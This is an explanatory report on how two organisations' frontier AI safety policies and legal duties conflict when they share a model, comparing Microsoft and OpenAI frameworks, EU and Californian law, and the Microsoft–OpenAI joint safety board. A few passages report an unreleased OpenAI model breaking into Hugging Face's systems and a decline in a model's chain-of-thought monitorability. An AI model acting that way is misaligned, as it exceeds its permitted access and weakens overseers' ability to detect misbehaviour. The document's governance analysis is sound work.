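# When two organisations' AI safety policies conflict in a joint project

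## What can conflict when two organisations share an AI model?

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and using the results to decide whether to continue training or release a model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Sixteen companies promised their own policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

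The companies wrote these documents separately, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". These differences don't cause a problem for a company that builds and sells its own model, because it has only its own policy to follow. But when two organisations train a model together, or one sells a model the other built, both policies may apply to it, and the partners need to know which to follow.

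### Inside a frontier safety policy

Most of the policies follow the same sequence. The developer names its risk categories, the kinds of severe harm that a model might cause or help someone cause; biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in nearly every list. In each category it describes one or more capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its protections or halt. It then runs evaluations, tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. If so, the developer adds safeguards: it trains the model to refuse certain requests, monitors use, restricts access, and guards the weights against theft. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.)

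The last step is deciding whether to proceed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, separates this decision from the capability threshold. Crossing a threshold means a model could enable extreme harm if released without further protection. The decision to proceed depends on whether the risk that remains after adding protections is low enough.

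A Critical rating for cybersecurity changed what OpenAI had to do before releasing GPT-6 Astra, but did not rule out release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its main risk categories. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity. Further evaluations confirmed that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to build an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. On a set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also planned to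 limit the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. It released the model in September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

### Usage policies and ethics principles

A usage policy lists what a developer's customers and partners may not do with a model, whereas a frontier safety policy governs the developer's own conduct. The same subject can fall under either. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. In February 2026, by contrast, Microsoft added "harmful manipulation" to the capabilities it tracks under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it kept its ban on customers using its services to manipulate people.

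Ethics principles, such as commitments to fairness or privacy, are broader than frontier safety policies and apply to ordinary models as well as the most capable ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier safety policies as an addition to a company's general risk management, for harms that are large, credible, fast or irreversible, and worse than existing tools allow. Microsoft leaves risks that depend on local law and custom to its general programme. Two partners could therefore have matching frontier safety policies and still disagree about biased outputs.

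### Four ways to share a model

Organisations co-develop a model when two or more of them contribute to training or substantially altering it, which includes joint training and substantial fine-tuning. In joint training, both organisations contribute resources such as data, staff or computing power, and both may end up holding the weights. In fine-tuning, one organisation trains the other's existing model further. That can add abilities or weaken refusals, so the first developer's test results may no longer apply to the model that reaches users. Microsoft repeats its in-depth assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability. How much fine-tuning brings a partner's model under Microsoft's policy in the first place is a separate question.

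In co-deployment, one organisation's model reaches users through another's product, cloud or operation. A cloud company may host the model, which puts the weights on its machines and gives it a say in security and monitoring. Or a company may build the model into a product through a remote connection, in which case it never holds the weights but chooses the users, the instructions and the tools the model can operate. Partners in co-deployment are more likely to disagree about who gets access, who watches for misuse and what customers may do than about whether to stop training, a dispute that can arise in co-development.

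### Three kinds of conflict

A *coverage gap* is a risk or activity that only one partner's policy addresses. A *difference in strictness* exists when both policies address the same risk or activity and following the stricter one satisfies both. A *contradiction* exists when no course of action satisfies both policies.

Microsoft and OpenAI make a useful comparison because both have published detailed thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, has the same title as Microsoft's and explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its own approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the Preparedness Framework was being revised. The report came after an unreleased OpenAI model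 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September OpenAI still rated Astra by the thresholds in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025.

| | Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Threats to national security or large-scale public safety; no figure | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
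| Risk categories | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical; none yet for loss of control or manipulation | Tiers 1, 2 and 3; none yet for manipulation | High and Critical |
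| Help with a known biological weapon | High if it gives meaningful help to someone with, say, a science education; critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person | Tier 2 if it gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background | High, in the same words as Tier 2 |
| Highest cyber level | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or enables experts to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Same as Tier 3 |
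| Before release | At high or critical, further review and safeguards until the model rates low or medium; senior executives approve | Remaining risk within acceptable levels, with a safety margin and a written justification | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; at Critical, such safeguards during development too |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause development and deployment | No release | No release; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

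Microsoft's weapons thresholds cover nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI's may not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists these weapons only as a subject for research and sets no threshold for them. OpenAI's newer document names the category, but its Tier 2 and Tier 3 descriptions mention only biological and chemical threats. If a joint model gave a science graduate meaningful help in building a known type of radiological device, Microsoft would have to rate it high, while no OpenAI threshold would clearly apply. OpenAI does commit to raising its safeguards in consultation with the US government if such an ability appears.

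The policies of other pairs of companies differ more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that Anthropic had none in the February 2026 version of its policy. Anthropic still tested for cyber abilities, but its policy did not require it to add safeguards in response to any result.

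Microsoft's policy is stricter than OpenAI's on some points and less strict on others. OpenAI's policy imposes duties during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. Microsoft also increases security for a dangerous model and pauses work if it cannot control a risk, but its requirements for each risk level concern deployment. Microsoft has the more definite test for release, since the model must return to low or medium risk once safeguards are in place. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the risk is "sufficiently" small, and leadership decides. Partners could meet all of these demands by following the stricter requirement on each point.

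Contradictions are rarer than one might expect, because at least one of the policies has to require some action. Partners can obey two prohibitions by doing nothing. The most likely source of a contradiction is a duty to publish. Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's evaluations and its risk classification, and OpenAI promises to publish the results in each main category along with its reasons for a major release. Suppose one of them works with a defence laboratory that tests the model against classified weapons data and forbids disclosure of any result. Once the model is on the market, the company would have to give the public an account of its tests while keeping the laboratory's results secret.

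Exceptions remove much of this difficulty. Microsoft can withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive information, and OpenAI can redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. A short summary might then satisfy everyone, unless the laboratory kept even the rating secret.

### Why equal labels need not mean equal danger

Microsoft and OpenAI both use the word "critical", but they define it differently. In cybersecurity, Microsoft can rate a model critical if it makes an unskilled person much better at finding and exploiting major flaws. OpenAI reserves the rating for a model that does such work with little or no human direction. For biological weapons, Microsoft would rate a model critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known agent. OpenAI would rate the same model High, unless it could also carry out the whole process by itself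 or help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent. A contract clause that stopped training "when the model becomes critical" would therefore mean different things to the two companies.

Two organisations' risk ratings can also diverge over time because they use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model would help a would-be weapon maker compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's assessment also considers how much the model adds to what is available now, including models whose weights anyone can download. As those models improve, the same system could get a lower rating from Microsoft while its OpenAI rating stayed the same. The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep", but notes that a fixed one could disadvantage a careful developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's approach is not wholly fixed, because it may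 relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

Some thresholds describe what a model can do and others describe what would follow. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are of the first type; Google DeepMind's turns on additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that one model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. To put such thresholds on a common scale, they estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack as

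$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights, since anyone can then copy the model and strip out its protections. With an invented factor of 0.2 for a partner that serves only vetted customers, the expected harm is a fifth of what it would be if the other partner sold the same model to the public. The capability rating would be identical in both cases. The paper's own inputs are illustrative estimates, so the formula is better for exposing this kind of disagreement than for settling it with a number.

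Even one company's label can be hard to interpret. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many thresholds leave it unclear whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only partial credit for defining the risk it would tolerate, because OpenAI had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to its figure of thousands of deaths. Partners who want to compare labels also need to know the test conditions and the assumed attacker.

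### When a published policy binds a partner

A published policy binds the organisation that wrote it, through reputation and, for some companies, now also through law. California's Senate Bill 53, in METR's quotation, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This duty covers the developer's own framework, so a partner has to follow that framework only if a contract or another law requires it. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on a model's provider. The provider is the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its most capable models in the EU.

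The contract has to name the exact document. A clause that referred only to "OpenAI's safety policy" could mean either of two documents, one with a harm figure of 50 deaths and the other with a figure in the thousands.

The partners also have to settle what happens when their policies differ. Under a stricter rule, the more demanding policy applies on each point. Under a lead-party rule, one named partner's policy governs the whole project. A joint safety board is a committee of both partners that must approve specified steps, such as a release. A stop right lets one partner halt an activity on safety grounds without the other's consent. Partners can combine these arrangements, but they always need a default state, which sets whether the model is paused or continues while a dispute is unresolved. If customers already use the model, continuing leaves the public exposed to the disputed risk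 until the partners agree, while pausing cuts off every customer, including those whose use neither partner objects to.

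## Which partner's policy and legal duties cover a shared model?

Two partners' policies can conflict only if both cover the shared model. Often only one policy does, because most companies write their policies for models they develop themselves. The law uses other tests, such as who trained the model and whose name it carries on the market. A company can therefore have legal duties for a model that its own policy doesn't cover.

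### Which models each policy covers

Amazon has one of the plainest scope clauses. It promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its thresholds unless it has appropriate safeguards. The promise doesn't cover the other companies' models, including Anthropic's, that Amazon sells access to through its cloud business. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise covers Google's own frontier models. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy describes how it handles risks "as our models become more capable".

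This wording is clear for a model with one developer, but not for one that two companies trained together. Amazon could call such a model its own, its partner's, or both companies'. The partners can remove the doubt by naming the model in their contract and listing the policies that cover it.

A policy may also apply long before anyone sells the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on unreleased models and discusses at length the risks from models used inside the company. If Anthropic treated a jointly trained model as its own, its partner could face Anthropic's requirements while the model was still an internal research tool.

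OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers frontier models as California law defines them and models with "systemic risk" as EU law defines them. Its risk assessments apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. They might not apply to a model that OpenAI helped train but only its partner released. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework could still apply, because it doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

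Microsoft has the most detailed clause of the five, and the only one with a rule for altering another company's model. It screens any model that falls under the frontier requirements of the EU, California or New York. It also screens any model, its own or a third party's, that it fine-tunes with more than one third of the computing power used to train the base model. The screening uses general tests of skills such as reasoning, software engineering and planning. Only a model that shows frontier capabilities gets the deeper assessment that produces a risk rating. Microsoft repeats the screening at least every six months.

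### Models that a partner only hosts

Microsoft's policy is ambiguous about models that the company hosts without altering. *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, September 2026) announced that Microsoft would offer OpenAI's new model through a limited access programme on its Foundry platform. Microsoft's policy covers "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". Read literally, that includes Astra, even though OpenAI built it.

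A narrower reading fits the rest of the document better. Elsewhere, Microsoft says the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The fine-tuning clause would also add little if the policy already covered every third-party frontier model on Microsoft's servers. On this reading, Microsoft's policy doesn't require a separate risk rating for Astra, and OpenAI's rating is the only one that a published frontier policy requires. Microsoft's general AI programme, which applies to all models it develops and deploys, would still cover Astra.

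The choice of reading matters because the two companies might reach different results. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also found a substantial decline in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Microsoft lists loss of control among the risks it tracks. A second assessment could examine whether the safeguards Microsoft runs on its own platform depend on that kind of monitoring.

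Even where the host's policy doesn't apply, a contract can bind the host to the developer's requirements. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its Bedrock platform. Customers first had to agree to data sharing, because Anthropic required human review and 30 days' retention of inputs and outputs. Under the later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS operates these safeguards itself. It keeps inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, may have people review flagged material, and doesn't pass the stored data to the developer. ConductAtlas, which keeps records of companies' terms, also quotes a clause that forbids AWS's customers from disabling safety features built into the hosted models.

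One partner's legal duty can affect the other in the same way. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic asked AWS on 12 June to revoke all users' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. The models had been available for three days. Amazon had to withdraw them from its customers, although its safety policy had no bearing on the decision.

### How the one-third rule works

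Developers measure training compute by counting the arithmetic operations that the computers perform. Let $C$ be the number of operations used to train the base model and $F$ the number used to fine-tune it. Microsoft's rule requires a screening when

$$F > \frac{C}{3}$$

If another company built the base model and Microsoft doesn't know $C$, Microsoft uses $10^{25}$ instead. The trigger is then about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

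Suppose a partner trained a base model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and Microsoft is considering two ways to fine-tune it. The smaller run would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 20% of the original compute, and wouldn't trigger the rule. The larger would take $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, or 40%, and would. If the partner kept its compute secret, both runs would exceed the default and Microsoft would have to screen the model in either case. The same two runs give different results for other base models:

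| Compute used for the base model | Fine-tuning must exceed | Run of $6 \times 10^{24}$ | Run of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{24}$ | Screened | Screened |
| $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ | Not screened | Screened |
| $3 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | Not screened | Not screened |
| Unknown | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Screened | Screened |

A partner can therefore change what Microsoft's policy requires by disclosing one number. For a very large base model, disclosure raises the threshold. At $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, it is thirty times the default. This is odd, because a larger base model is probably more dangerous.

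Compute is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. A short run can weaken a model's refusals while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Microsoft promises to repeat its deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning, but only for models that have already had one. A third-party model that Microsoft fine-tuned with 20% of the original compute might therefore miss both checks. To prevent this, the partners could agree to retest after any fine-tuning that might alter refusals or dangerous abilities, however little compute it uses.

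### Who is the provider in the European Union?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use the same fraction for a different purpose, to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties of its own. Under the EU's AI Act, most of these duties fall on the provider, the company whose name the model carries on the market.

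Two companies can do the same technical work and end up with different legal roles. If a company releases a model that another company built on its behalf, the company that releases it is the provider. If a developer uploads its own model to a repository that someone else runs, the developer remains the provider. The same seems to be true when a cloud host sells a model under the developer's name, though the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

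The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), this depends on the facts and the contractual arrangements. A university that coordinates a project among several companies could therefore become responsible for a model it did little to train. To meet that responsibility, it would need its partners' test results and the power to delay a release, but being the coordinator doesn't automatically give it either.

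A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats fine-tuning with more than a third of the compute used to train the original model as an indication of such a change. It chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters much the same, so a run at 40% of the original compute uses roughly 40% as many examples as the original training.

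In the worked example, the 40% run would make Microsoft a provider in the EU and the 20% run would not. Secrecy matters less here than under Microsoft's policy, because the guidelines allow the default of one third of $10^{25}$ only if the modifying company can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it. If Microsoft could estimate that its partner had used about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the smaller run would stay below the European threshold even though it triggered Microsoft's rule.

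The new provider's duties depend on the base model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifying company need only document its own changes and the new training data. But the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and a company that becomes the provider of a modified version must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. It has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The original developer still has the same duties for the base model. The partners would then be providers of two closely related models, and each would be responsible for its own risk assessment.

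A model kept in-house may still fall under these rules. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. After OpenAI reported that an internal research model had played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued that companies can't assume their unreleased models are outside the Act. Partners who train a model only to improve their own products may therefore need to settle who its provider is.

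All of this rests on guidelines that don't bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that relies on a different reading has to be ready to defend it.

### The Code of Practice and European enforcement

A provider can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A signatory whose models pose systemic risk must write a safety and security framework and assign responsibility for carrying it out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must also get enough staff, money, computing power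 and access to information.

The Code assigns these responsibilities within a provider, not between partners. At OpenAI, for example, the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk in the EU, while a separate OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California. In a joint project, the person responsible for a risk at the provider may depend on testers and servers at the other company. The provider would then need a contractual right to the test results and resources, because the Code gives it no authority over its partner's staff.

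The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

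Partners can also bring in the regulator themselves. Providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models, covering matters such as intended tasks, technical integration and acceptable use. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened a channel for these companies to complain if they believe a provider falls short on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. A partner that can't get safety information under its contract may be able to complain to the AI Office, but this is unlikely to settle a dispute over an imminent release in time.

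### Who is a frontier developer in California and New York?

The American state laws focus on who trains a model rather than who puts it on the market. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute on it. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

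The model in the worked example falls outside this law because even the larger run brings its total to only $4.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Microsoft could therefore be the model's provider in Europe even though neither partner would be its frontier developer in California.

Two partners can both be frontier developers of one model, since the definition doesn't limit a model to one developer. If each uses more than $10^{26}$ operations on it, both clearly qualify. Shared training runs are harder to classify. Suppose the partners split a run of $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations equally. California could attribute the whole run to each of them, because they started it together. Each partner could reply that the threshold applies to the compute "the person has used", and that it used only $8 \times 10^{25}$. The definition has no rule for dividing a shared run, so careful partners would assume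 both are covered.

The revenue test counts affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or have a common controller. If two large companies own a joint venture equally and neither controls it, the venture might have too little revenue to count as large. On the wording alone, it could then train a frontier model without having to publish a framework. California could still argue that the parents had started the training themselves and were frontier developers in their own right.

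The European and Californian tests can give different results when a partner fine-tunes a model. If the base model was trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and the partner fine-tunes it with $8 \times 10^{25}$, or 40% of that, the partner would probably become the provider of the new version in the EU. In California, the new version is a frontier model, but the partner probably isn't a frontier developer because it used less than $10^{26}$ operations of its own. However, the rule that adds fine-tuning to the original run leaves some room for the opposite view.

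New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its definitions close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, so shared training runs raise the same difficulty in New York. Microsoft already names the Act in its scope clause.

The federal government may still override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a successful court challenge, and OpenAI still treated California's law as binding in its May 2026 framework. Partners who rely on SB 53 to make each other follow a published policy should put the same obligation in their contract, which would normally remain in force if the statute were overridden or struck down.

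### When is it unlawful to break a published policy?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. A partner that sees the other company skip a promised test can report it, but can't use the statute to force the company to run the test or to recover any losses the partner suffers.

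The duty applies to the framework that the company publishes under the law, which may not be its most demanding policy. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose and describes its Preparedness Framework as covering practices that may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has two documents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, but the company still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework". If either company broke only its voluntary policy, California would have a weaker case. OpenAI's two documents aren't fully separate, however, because the legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment.

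The exact wording also affects what counts as a breach. OpenAI would break its framework if it released a model after finding the remaining risk unacceptable, but not if it consulted no outside experts, because it says only that it "may" seek their advice. A partner that regards outside testing as essential can't rely on the published policy to secure it.

False statements are a separate ground for liability. SB 53 forbids a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That prohibition could cover a claim about a voluntary policy even if breaking the policy was lawful.

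Federal consumer-protection law works similarly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which include misleading claims that matter to customers. A company that advertised a safety test it never ran could violate this law even if no statute required the test. The law applies regardless of the size of the training run, so it also covers developers too small for SB 53. It also applies to a partner that repeats the claim in its own marketing.

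In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. Such an order gathers information and doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law. To bring a deception case, the FTC would still have to show that a company's practice contradicted a particular statement. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would explicitly forbid a developer to lie about compliance with its own framework. The FTC would then have less need to argue that a long technical policy is the kind of claim that misleads consumers.

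In the EU, a provider that departs from its Code of Practice framework doesn't automatically violate the AI Act, because the Code is voluntary. But it can no longer cite the Code as evidence of compliance on the point where it departed, and must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements.

### Can a contract move these duties to the other partner?

Partners can divide the work of compliance by contract, but they can't simply agree which of them a law applies to. Suppose Company A develops a model and sells it in the EU under its own name, and its contract makes Company B "solely responsible" for the AI Act. Company A is still the provider, so the Commission can demand documents from it and fine it. The clause only gives Company A a claim against Company B afterwards.

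The partners can change the facts on which the law depends. Under EU law, if Company B commissions the model from Company A and releases it under Company B's name, Company B is the provider. If Company A supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use there, but Company B builds it into a product for the European market, the Commission treats Company B as the model's provider. California's definition depends on training, so a new brand name would make no difference there. The partners would have to change who trains the model or how much compute each one uses.

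The choice of provider also changes the size of the possible fine. The 3% limit comes to €6 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of €200 billion, and €60 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion. If the larger company is the provider and the smaller one promises to reimburse any fine, the amount owed could exceed the smaller company's entire turnover. A court may also refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse a penalty for deliberate wrongdoing. A right to see the test results and stop the release would protect the larger company better than a claim for money after the harm has occurred.

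A promise to share the cost of fines would also have to outlast the project, because the Commission could reach a decision years after the project ended. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported in October that draft EU rules would restart the five-year time limit on fines after any of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years.

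## How have AI companies that share a model divided safety decisions?

Microsoft and OpenAI have the best-documented arrangement for sharing safety decisions. They have worked together since 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft sold access to them and built them into products such as Bing. From 2021 the companies also had a joint process for reviewing new models before release. They haven't published their contract, so the evidence comes from their own announcements, journalists' reports and testimony in a 2026 lawsuit.

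### A merger clause in the 2019 deal

The partnership began with a dispute over whether a contract could undercut a published safety promise. In the "merge and assist" clause of its charter, OpenAI promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with and start helping another developer that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can.

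During the negotiations with Microsoft, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping this clause at the top. This account comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

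If the account is right, OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging, but it needed Microsoft's consent for half of what it had promised in its charter. Readers could not have learned about this requirement from the charter alone.

### How the joint safety board worked

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board, in 2021, two years before the first frontier safety policy. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI safety summit in autumn 2023.

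The companies jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a later product. Staff then prepared detailed documents for the board, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (its general internal rules for AI) and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The documents recorded how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate. The board used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

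Microsoft ran a second review by itself, testing the model inside the finished product, where it could add further safeguards and measure their effect. The two companies therefore shared the decision about the model, but Microsoft alone decided about its products.

Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. By Microsoft's account, it and OpenAI tested the underlying model together before a team of specialists tried to make the chatbot misbehave and other testers used it as ordinary people would. Microsoft's safeguards included filters on the chatbot's output, written instructions to guide its behaviour, a gradual release, and a limit on the number of exchanges in each conversation.

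Joint thresholds avoid one problem with separate policies, since both partners use the same definition of a dangerous model. But Microsoft's description leaves out the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell which models needed approval. It also omits who sat on the board, whether each company could block a release the other wanted, and what happened to a model while the members disagreed.

### The test in India

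The first evidence of a breach came from users in India, who were complaining on a Microsoft support forum about the Bing chatbot's behaviour in late November 2022, more than two months before its Western launch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the posts after the launch, and Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users seemed to have used the chatbot months early. A Microsoft spokesperson told Futurism, for its article *Beta Busted*, that "Sydney", the name the chatbot sometimes gave itself, was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models". Microsoft had begun testing that feature more than a year before. The statement confirmed early testing but did not establish which model the Indian users had used.

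In a June 2024 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing Microsoft was testing in India contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft began the test without the joint board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from extending the release. He also said OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

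Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms.

Shaw's mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's paper, which dates the board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them. The companies may have had the process before they had a board of that name, in which case GPT-4 would still have needed a review in 2022.

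The New Yorker's investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, repeated the allegation with more support. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that the journalists drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the journalists, Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam also reports that, after publication, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

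That confirmation would mean Shaw's denial was wrong about the central fact. However, Madhyamam is an Indian news site summarising another publication's work, and it doesn't quote Microsoft. The reported confirmation also covers only which model Microsoft used, not whether Microsoft accepts that it needed the board's approval. The evidence that Microsoft lacked approval comes from Kokotajlo's second-hand account, the New Yorker's report and an earlier investigation by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. All three probably depend heavily on people who worked at OpenAI, so they aren't fully independent, but they agree that Microsoft skipped a review that OpenAI's staff thought was compulsory.

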